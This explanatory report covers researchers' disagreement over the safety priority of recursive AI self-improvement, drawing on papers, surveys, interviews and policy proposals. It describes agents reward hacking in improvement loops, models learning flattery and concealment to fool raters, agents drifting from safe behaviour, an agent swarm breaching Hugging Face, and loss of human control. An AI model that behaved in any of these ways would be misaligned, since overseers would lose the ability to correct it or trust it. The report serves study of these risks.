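# How AI researchers disagree about the safety priority of recursive self-improvement research

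## What recursive self-improvement research is and why its safety is disputed

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system carries out the next round of improvement. The first formal workshop on RSI was planned for April 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). That January, the magazine Foom asked the organizers why their proposal and website included so little about safety. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that the research was "unconscionable". Mingchen Zhuge, one of the organizers, agreed that the safety emphasis could be clearer but said RSI was still "at an early stage".

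Researchers disagree partly because they use "recursive self-improvement" for both a chatbot that corrects its own draft and an AI system that designs its successor without human help. A precaution that makes sense for the system designing its successor would be absurd for the chatbot.

### A self-improvement loop in numbers

Most work in the field uses some form of self-improvement loop, in which a system repeatedly proposes a change to itself, tests it, and keeps it if the test score rises. For example, an agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a code editor, might solve 20 of 100 programming tasks. It then edits its own code and solves 23 on the same test, so the edit stays, and the edited agent proposes the next one. If the score had dropped to 19, the agent would have kept its old code and tried something else.

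The score measures how well the agent solves tasks but does not directly measure how well it finds good edits, and an agent can get much better at one without getting any better at the other. Suppose the agent starts at 20 tasks and solves three more after each round. It gets steadily better at tasks but no better at improving, and it reaches 100 in the 27th round. If each gain is instead half the one before, the gains of 3, 1.5, 0.75 and so on add up to 6, so the agent never quite reaches 26. If each gain is 1.2 times the one before, it reaches 100 in the 11th round.

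If r is the ratio of each gain to the previous one, the score after n rounds is 20 + 3(1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹), and the outcome depends mainly on whether r stays below 1. An intelligence explosion is the hypothetical case in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than the last and without needing human help. In this toy model, that would require r to stay above 1 for many rounds, on a measure of ability that isn't capped at 100.

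Two or three rising scores are weak evidence about r and may not even show progress. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will often score 16 on one run of 100 tasks and 24 on another, so the jump from 20 to 23 could be luck, and the loop would keep the edit anyway. The loop would also keep an edit that makes the agent exploit a flaw in the test instead of doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking.

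*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a real loop of this kind. Over eight days, a system called AIDE² produced 99 rewrites of an AI research agent and kept seven. The agent's score on hidden test data rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that engineers at Weco AI, the researchers' company, had developed over two years scored 0.749. Reward hacking also fell, from 55% to 32%, on a separate set of tasks that involved writing code for graphics chips, although the loop never selected for less reward hacking.

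But the engineers' agent, not the rewritten agents, proposed all 99 rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite became the code that the next round edited. The run does not meet the stricter definition, under which the improved system also does the improving.

The researchers tested the missing step separately, in what they call an "ignition test". Six runs of 50 steps started from the same rewritten agent. The rewritten agent proposed the edits in three of them, and the engineers' agent did in the other three. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The runs in which the rewritten agent proposed the edits got near their final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the other three, which would be an important result if it held up. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive because there were only three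 runs on each side, and say a decisive one would cost too much. So AIDE² is good evidence that a loop can make an agent better at research tasks, but it provides no evidence yet that the loop makes the agent better at improving agents.

### Four activities under one name

In the mildest form of self-improvement, a model drafts an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it, and the improvement is lost when the conversation ends. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers posted since 2024, cites an influential finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. Newer systems therefore check the draft against something external, such as the results of running its code.

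A system can also change its own prompts, memory or tools. These are part of what engineers call the harness, the ordinary text and code around the model, which an agent can edit without changing the model itself. The changes accumulate from one task to the next. AIDE² is an example of this kind of self-improvement.

Retraining a model on data it generated changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The model writes problems, solutions or grades for its own work, and is then trained on them. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) count synthetic data and models that judge other models' output among the standard building blocks of frontier systems. They describe AI that rewrites its own code and architecture as "still in its infancy".

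Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI researchers and engineers, from coding to designing experiments. This work may improve a later model rather than the system that did it. Of the published systems Chen and colleagues found, A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a full cycle. It ran the later training stages of a mid-sized language model for several weeks with no human in the loop, although people had set the objective and the range of things it could try. The system proposed changes to data and method, launched the runs and decided what to keep. Its model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry had 0.87. Partway through, its internal test score kept rising while the external score did not, and the system began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign.

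Academic papers mostly study the first three activities. Chen and colleagues sort 393 papers under improvement during use, which includes both answer revision and harness changes, and 340 under retraining. Another 318 concern the judges and tests used to determine what counts as an improvement. Automated research accounts for 139, and theory, limits and safety together for 60. These proportions partly reflect the search terms Chen and colleagues chose. Their broader finding, which does not depend on exact counts, is that nearly all of this work improves a system against a fixed outside standard, usually with a person auditing the results. They call this bounded self-refinement and reserve "open-ended" RSI for systems that also rewrite the standard, of which they found few examples.

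The frontier labs, which train the most capable models, use several of these methods, but they use "RSI" to mean automated AI research. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. The organizers of the ICLR 2026 workshop used it much more broadly and invited papers on memory, tools and adaptation during use. A researcher thinking of agent memory and a critic thinking of Anthropic's definition could disagree about whether "RSI" is dangerous without disagreeing about any particular system. Outsiders also see only the work that the labs publish, which adds to the confusion.

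### Expert opinion before the current systems

The worry is much older than the technology. The mathematician I. J. Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. He thought the resulting "explosion" would lead to Utopia or to human extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

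Good's better-known version appeared in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

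Good's argument establishes that a machine better than any human designer could build at least one improved successor. An explosion also requires that improvements not become harder to find so quickly that the gains die away, which is the assumption about r in the invented loop. Good gives no reason for this assumption and writes only that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over that reason in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to improve a set of tools, use them to build better tools, and continue in private until it can take over the world economy. The closest real example he found was Douglas Engelbart's team, which aimed to build tools for building better tools and by 1968 could demonstrate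 the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and displaced nobody. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a small team of AI minds would do any better.

Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input or changes its structure. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. Hanson expected information to leak between competitors, as it had in farming and industry, so that no winner would outrun the rest of the world. The disagreement mattered for safety because if a single project's AI can get that far ahead, everyone has a stake in that AI's goals.

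In the same period, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked a panel of established researchers to consider the matter. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* page lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. They wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel met at Asilomar, where biologists had debated the hazards of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman thought the two situations were very different because the biologists had faced a sudden new power, while AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own scientists found somewhat disappointing.

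The panel's members still agreed that more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on its likelihood and risks. In his later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the mood favoured careful study without "high urgency for immediate action", and that the warnings came from outside AI. He wrote that five years on, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had begun to work.

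### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The strongest new evidence comes from Anthropic, whose commercial interest in AI warrants a careful reading. The company reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic admits that lines of code are a poor measure of progress. A more informative measure is a test it repeats with every new model, which must speed up code that trains a small AI system without failing the correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

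Anthropic also gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In terms of the invented loop, AI now does much of the work inside each round, while humans still decide what the test should be. Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet" on full RSI.

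Academic interest rose at the same time. In Chen and colleagues' main sample, the number of papers per quarter grew from single digits in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. The ICLR workshop's organizers wrote that RSI was "no longer a speculative vision" and had become "a concrete systems problem".

Warnings now also come from inside the field. In December 2025, OpenAI described RSI as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Scientific American reported that Anthropic's June essay called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki warned that advanced systems were nearing the ability to improve themselves recursively, if the AI-generated summary in OECD's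 *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026) is accurate. The Engelbart comparison still has some force, since none of these companies has shown a loop that speeds itself up without people. But the 2009 panel could be calm because progress was slow, and that reason no longer holds.

### Possibility, danger and duty

Arguments about RSI research tend to mix three questions. One is whether RSI is possible, at least in the strong form Good had in mind. Chen and colleagues report an economic study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four frontier labs to estimate whether research labour can substitute for computing power. If it can, a large number of AI systems doing research could speed up progress through better software alone. If it can't, a shortage of chips would limit progress however many such systems there were. One version of their model implies that labour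 can substitute for computing power, while another, which accounts for the scale of the largest training runs, implies that it can't. Some theoretical results also support scepticism, including an argument that a system can't improve without limit by training itself without fresh outside information. Chen and colleagues note that none of these results limits what bounded loops could do under human direction.

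Whether RSI is dangerous is a separate question from whether it leads to an intelligence explosion. A loop that stalls after a few rounds can still do harm if it kept an edit that made the agent less safe, and Chen and colleagues cite work in which self-modifying agents drifted away from safe behaviour with no attacker involved. Anthropic is concerned that misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend, could compound as each model shapes the next. An explosion could in principle also go well, if Good's docility condition held.

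The remaining question is whether the people who do this research are obliged to work on its safety now, and the answers to the other two questions do not settle it. The AAAI panel doubted that an explosion would happen and still recommended research on it. Jeff Clune, a prominent builder of self-improving systems, accepts the danger and continues to build them, as he explains in his essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Even if the research could be dangerous, these researchers are obliged to work on safety now only if such work would be useful at this stage and is their responsibility. Zhuge told Foom that no one wants a stronger AI to go out of control, so he and Krueger do not obviously disagree about the danger. Zhuge's reply is a form of the early-stage argument, which claims that the research is too immature for a dedicated safety focus to be needed or useful yet.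 The other common defence, the separability argument, grants that the safety work is needed but holds that other people can do it without loss, in other venues or later.

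## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' views

The exchange between Krueger and Zhuge does not show how common either position is among AI researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which Krueger wrote with Field and Douglas, provides the most detailed evidence. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, about AI systems that do AI research. Surveys reach far more people, but most of them cover AI risk in general rather than RSI.

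### How the interviews worked

The researchers invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Seven had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from workshops at the large machine learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS, including a workshop on models that improve themselves without human supervision. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and through contacts from ML Alignment and Theory Scholars (MATS), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI safety and governance. Severin Field, who conducted the interviews, asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

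Seven participants worked at frontier labs and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues describe the whole group as leading researchers, though five of the academics were PhD students.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions. Field asked first how AI would speed up AI research, then what companies would do with AI systems that could do this, and finally about risks and rules. He defined these systems broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". A participant could therefore worry about these systems without expecting an intelligence explosion.

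Field read the transcripts, listed the recurring themes and marked where each one appeared. No second person marked the themes independently, so nobody knows how often two readers would have agreed. A count such as 18 of 25 means that Field found the theme in 18 conversations, not that the other seven participants disagreed. For the charts that sort participants by position, the researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each anonymized transcript, with "unclear" as an option.

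### Worry about automation, doubt about an explosion

Twenty of the 25 participants named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify every other risk. "It just speeds up other threat models," a researcher at a nonprofit told Field. In 17 transcripts, participants feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Six participants raised the concentration of power in whichever company or country automated AI research first, and six raised the loss of human jobs and relevance.

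In sixteen transcripts, participants also doubted explosive growth for technical reasons, such as a shortage of computing power or the difficulty of generating original ideas. Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could achieve RSI. A somewhat larger group, mostly academics, thought it possible but showed little concern about the risks.

There were only 25 participants, so the groups of 20 and 16 must share at least 11 people. These people expressed doubt at some point that growth would be explosive but still placed automated AI research among the worst risks. Scepticism about an intelligence explosion therefore does not by itself explain why a researcher would give this work low safety priority.

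In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), an essay on the interviews, Field writes that participants accepted the "self-improvement" in RSI but disagreed about the "recursive" part, which is whether the gains compound and how soon. Of the 21 who gave a clear view, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers, while the others saw larger obstacles. Many participants, both optimists and sceptics, thought running experiments would be easier for AI than choosing which ones were worth running.

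Participants also disagreed about what to do, particularly about "red lines", fixed thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the risk people care about. Another participant feared that a line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. Several preferred requiring companies to report how far they had automated their research.

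Such reporting would matter more if labs kept their best systems to themselves, because outside safety researchers cannot test models they can't access. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, ten expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected a public release, and six gave mixed answers.

Summaries of the study sometimes claim more than its contents support. The paper's abstract says that 17 of 25 participants expected more internal use, but the body counts ten, or sixteen if mixed answers are included. The abstract also says that almost all participants favoured transparency measures, and Field's essay says they "universally agreed" on the need for visibility. The body reports that five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, though this is a narrower claim. Field also writes that the participants do not disagree about whether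 RSI is possible, although two of them dismissed it. The paper places the 2026 workshop on RSI at ICML, which Field's essay corrects to ICLR.

A bigger problem is that the findings may not apply to other researchers. The sample was not random, and 157 of the people invited did not take part. Searching for papers on intelligence explosions tends to find people who take the idea seriously enough to write about it, even as critics. MATS funded the study and supplied some of the contacts. Krueger, who supervised the study, thinks recursive self-improvement research should not be happening, and the script Field read aloud before each interview named him as supervisor. Before asking participants about risks, Field also asked them about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to superintelligence within a year. All of this could have raised the reported level of concern, although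 the researchers tried to find dissenters.

The figure of 20 in 25 therefore shows that the concern is common among people who have thought about automated AI research, including people who build frontier systems, but it doesn't establish that 80% of AI researchers share it. None of the 14 core questions covered how much effort should go into safety research, or whether the people who build self-improving systems should do that research themselves.

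### Why labs and universities differ

The clearest divide in the interviews is between researchers at frontier labs and those at universities. Every participant at a frontier lab described regular internal discussions about recursive improvement, which they said management encouraged. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised concerns about it on their own. Academics had often given the subject little thought. A PhD student doubted that most AI researchers "even think about this problem".

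Some participants thought that academics avoid the subject because discussing it is bad for their careers. A PhD student said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while people discuss the same ideas freely in Silicon Valley. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture, where someone who does not criticize seems not to know enough. A lab researcher from outside academia claimed that academics fear losing funding if they discuss the subject, but no academic quoted in the study confirms this.

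If the PhD student is right, some academics who leave safety out of a paper or proposal may be following convention rather than expressing a judgement about the risk. Concern in universities would also be hard to measure, because worried academics would have a reason to keep quiet. Anonymous interviews help, but only for people who agree to be interviewed.

Participants offered three other explanations. Lab researchers have watched the technology improve from the inside, and one recalled that the objections people raised two and four years earlier "just turned out to be false". Believers are also more likely to leave universities for labs. Labs also answer to investors, which gives them a commercial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do.

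Academics should take lab researchers' greater concern seriously as evidence if it comes from better information, but they have good reason to discount it if the labs mainly attract believers and reward hype. The interviews cannot show which explanation is right, and both could be. Events since then give the first explanation some support. Participants named coding ability more often than any other milestone on the way to automated AI research, and Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote most of the company's merged code. But that report also comes from a lab, so it cannot rule out the commercial explanation.

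Views also do not split cleanly between labs and academia. Of the 25 participants, 20 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, including at least four of the nine academics. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a lab researcher rejected the "all or nothing" view of self-improvement and expected gradual change that people could observe. The academics seem to have disagreed among themselves more than the lab researchers did.

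A later statement shows that concern inside the labs extends well beyond the people Field met. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In his August essay, Field counted 1,224 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief executive. The statement doesn't show what share of lab employees agree, because it lists only those who signed. The signatories asked for the option to slow down later, which someone can support while continuing to automate AI research today.

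The evidence on differences between countries is limited to a handful of personal impressions, and Field and colleagues call the comparisons speculative. A professor at a university in China told Field that people on the social network Weibo do not think an intelligence explosion is possible, and that Chinese AI companies care about applications and making money. A few participants described similar scepticism in Germany and the United Kingdom.

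Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a Swedish summary of a questionnaire by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, describes 50 Nordic researchers and experts as divided over whether advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80%, while others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. These answers give some reason to doubt that Europeans are uniformly sceptical, but 50 people cannot represent a region, and the question was about advanced AI in general rather than recursive self-improvement.

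### Support for more safety research

AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has asked the most direct question about the priority of safety. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research. The figure was about 70% in the 2023 survey, according to an AI Impacts post that DailyAI quotes.

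AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 in leading AI conferences and journals, including ICLR. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio notes that the sample probably contains too few frontier lab employees, because the labs now publish less there. The answers also predate the changes of 2025 and 2026.

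A majority of this size suggests that few people who publish at these conferences are hostile to safety research. But "more" is relative to the current level, which respondents may judge very differently, and it doesn't specify who should do the additional work. Someone who builds self-improving agents and wants a separate group to study their safety could give the same answer as Krueger.

Researchers can also want more safety research without wanting slower AI development. AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. Faster and slower paces got 34% each and the current pace got 29%, so 63% preferred the current pace or a faster one. If similar groups answered this question and the one about safety research, at least 35% of researchers wanted more safety research but not a slower pace.

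In the survey's best-known result, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. The average was 18.3%. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in an earlier edition and regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that the survey invites speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. This limits the survey's relevance to the dispute about RSI, because a respondent who answered 10% might have been thinking of self-improving AI, engineered viruses or something else.

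Field ran a smaller survey before the interviews, with statements that come closer to the dispute. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field collected answers from 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of those he contacted. Two-thirds were academics and 9% were safety researchers. He found that:

- 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks".
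- 17% agreed that "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time".
- 43% agreed that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".
- 42% agreed that "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for this survey as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last statement, that AGI is too distant to worry about, is therefore the survey's closest equivalent to a question about automated AI research, and the closest to the early-stage argument. The percentages who agreed with it and with the first statement, that AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, add up to 119, so at least 19% of respondents agreed with both.

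These two beliefs are compatible if the catastrophes respondents had in mind do not require AGI. But the overlap also shows how little we can conclude from the 77%, since a researcher can easily be "concerned" without changing anything about his or her own work.

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. In his sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Familiarity had almost no correlation (0.09) with the view that technical researchers should be concerned.

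Field also had each participant read one of four articles, three of them warnings about advanced technology, and opinions barely changed. Unfamiliarity may explain some disagreement about how large the risk is, but it poorly explains disagreement about whether researchers should care. A short reading list would probably not resolve either disagreement.

### Why existential risk ranks low as a main worry

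*What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports the largest of these surveys, and its results seem at first to contradict the others. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues analysed 4,260 responses, collected in June and July 2024, from researchers who had written AI preprints. Only 3.4% of the answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk, and another 4% concerned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. In response to a separate question, 87% said the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks.

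O'Donovan and colleagues take the answers as a corrective to what they see as the AI safety field's focus on speculative, long-term risks. They also criticize AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters, which they think hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. The criticism has some merit, since knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at predicting humanity's future. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher can worry most about misinformation and still see a 10% chance of catastrophe.

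*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts from research, policy and industry. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. When the same experts picked their top three concerns, no kind of risk got more than 27%. Low agreement about which risk is most worrying is therefore weak evidence that researchers consider any particular risk minor.

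In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world effects. This is in tension with the idea that capability researchers can leave safety to others, although a researcher might accept blame for harm after the fact and still think that a specialist should do the work of preventing it. O'Donovan and colleagues also see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for how people use it.

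They also compared company researchers with university researchers, and the pattern was almost the reverse of that in the interviews. Company researchers were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI risks, and more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%). But these companies include every kind of firm, and few respondents can have worked at a frontier lab. The heightened concern in Field's interviews may therefore be specific to the few companies that train the most capable models, or to the people there who agree to be interviewed about it.

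### Questions about RSI itself

Neither O'Donovan and colleagues nor Field (2025) asked about RSI. Earlier editions of the AI Impacts survey included a question on whether respondents accepted an argument for an intelligence explosion, but the survey's question about the priority of safety research covers AI as a whole. No large survey therefore measures how much researchers want RSI research in particular to emphasize safety.

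In one small poll, Cybernews asked 103 researchers directly about RSI between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Under a definition that allows some human involvement, 26.2% thought that RSI already exists and another 21.4% expected it within two years. Only 2.9% said it would never happen.

The 26.2% figure is surprising because Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached full recursive self-improvement. Some respondents may have been thinking of agents that edit their own code, and others may have taken a generous view of how much the labs have automated, but the poll results don't show how many were in each group.

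Cybernews also asked how plausible it is that a self-improving system will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of the respondents, 30.4% said very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. The sample is so small that the 30.4% could easily be off by nine percentage points by chance, and researchers who already worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. But the worried outnumber the unworried by too much for sampling error alone to reverse the result.

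## The view that safety must come before further self-improvement research

Some researchers think safety work must come before further RSI research. Their argument has four premises: RSI leaves less time to find and fix failures, faults can pass from one generation of AI to the next, competitors will drop human checks that slow them down, and a failure may be irreversible. Only the last depends much on an intelligence explosion, so someone can doubt Good's prediction of one and still accept most of the argument.

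### The argument, premise by premise

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who won the 2018 Turing Award, told the news agency AFP in September 2026 that "society needs time to put in place what needs to be put in place" (*‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, The Straits Times). He was talking about treaties and institutions, but technical repairs also take time. Suppose developers need nine months to find a fault in a model and learn how to prevent it. If they train a new generation every twelve months, the repair is ready for the next one. But if AI helps them train a new generation every two months, they will have trained four more models before it is ready.

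Faster progress is enough to cause this problem, even without an intelligence explosion. But the example assumes that AI speeds up training new models more than it does repairs. If AI also cut the repair time from nine months to six weeks, the repair would again be ready for the next generation.

After a 2026 conference attended by lab employees and policy specialists, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Curve Bends You* that the labs were "terrified" they were moving too fast to solve even the known problems with current models. The conference rules kept him from naming anyone, so readers can't check who told him this or how many agreed.

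Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* gives a reason the same fault could do more harm in a more capable model. Developers first train a model to imitate human text, then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing human raters. The trained model behaves as if it were still pursuing those rewards. Because a model can fool its raters, training it to win their approval can also teach it flattery or concealment. A larger model with more training is better at finding actions that earn the reward, including ones its developers never intended.

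Bengio presents these ideas as hypotheses. He concludes that misbehaviour could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced ones. He has a stake in that conclusion because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing a different kind of AI. Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars in September, according to The Straits Times.

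Mowshowitz describes one way a fault in one model could reach the next. He says the labs plan to have current AI systems do much of the research on aligning later ones. He thinks that even a well-meaning AI could easily get this work wrong, and that "Mistakes get amplified up the chain".

Faults can accumulate even if nothing amplifies them. Suppose each generation adds one new fault and keeps a share m of the faults it inherited. If m is below 1, the total levels off at 1/(1 − m), which is two faults if m is 0.5 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. In this calculation, the total depends on how many generations pass and how many inherited faults people catch each time, not on the speed of progress.

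Companies also gain more speed by skipping human checks as AI accelerates the rest of their research. Suppose one round of research takes ten days, including two days of human review. A company that skips the review works 1.25 times as fast. If AI then does the other eight days' work ten times faster, the round takes 2.8 days with review and 0.8 without, so skipping the review makes the company 3.5 times as fast.

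Some people close to the labs describe this kind of pressure. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who thinks that embracing machines has long been the best predictor of an organization's success, so organizations hand more and more of themselves over to machines. The writer Ruxandra Teslo told a reporter that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

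But companies under public pressure have also added checks. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun work on a joint standards body, and OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded outside evaluators, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*. Competition makes human review harder for companies to keep, but they may still keep it.

The premise that failure could be irreversible is harder to support with current evidence. Bengio told AFP that AI might eventually be able to act in the physical world without people, and that one extreme outcome would be "the destruction of humanity". He said that shutting down a banking system would also be very serious. But people can rebuild a banking system. They could also recover from the best-known failure of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

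A permanent loss of control would require AI that can defeat people's attempts to correct it. Gradual progress could eventually produce such a system, but smaller failures like the July breach would probably come first and give people a chance to react. An intelligence explosion could leave no time for those warnings. The best argument for people who doubt that an explosion will happen is therefore that warnings would probably come first, but they still have to explain why companies and governments would act on them.

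### What the critics want done

People who accept these premises ask for very different things. Krueger thinks the research should not happen at all. He told Foom that it was "completely wild and crazy", and complained that researchers treat it like "some random, arcane math problem". Adding a safety panel to the ICLR workshop would not answer his objection. But taken literally, his objection applies to everything the organizers invited, including papers on how an agent stores memories, and the argument about inherited faults and lost control is much weaker for those papers.

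Bengio calls for a ban on fully autonomous RSI. According to BOL News, he argues that developers should not let AI systems independently build more capable successors if this could put them beyond meaningful human oversight. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that fully autonomous RSI isn't happening yet, so the ban wouldn't stop anything they acknowledge doing today. That makes it easy to accept now, but someone would have to detect when a company started doing it. BOL News reports that social media users doubted such a ban could be enforced, because governments would have to monitor training systems and computing infrastructure around the world.

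In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Mark Brakel (2026) makes the most direct demand that safety come first. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology. He wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done", a call he attributes to the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. He also wants countries to invest in hardware verification, which could help the United States and China enforce a future agreement.

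Brakel does not define RSI or specify what research would be enough. Companies can only limit their use of something they already use, and the labs deny having fully autonomous RSI. His demand for limits therefore only makes sense if it covers some of the automation they already have, which makes it broader than Bengio's.

The lab employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter asked for much less, only the option to slow down later. Jakub Pachocki signed it and reportedly gave his own warning in September, but he leads OpenAI's research, which the company uses AI to speed up, so his position is far from Krueger's.

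Other proposals concern measurement. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants the government to get reports on how much of the research loop companies have automated. Any agreement to pace development would also require a way to measure it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* podcast that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred "pacing" to "pause". Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI has since suggested tracking perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

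The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes people can stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. His approach only works if AI progress stays below some speed limit, and he has no good proposal for imposing one.

### Weak and strong recursion

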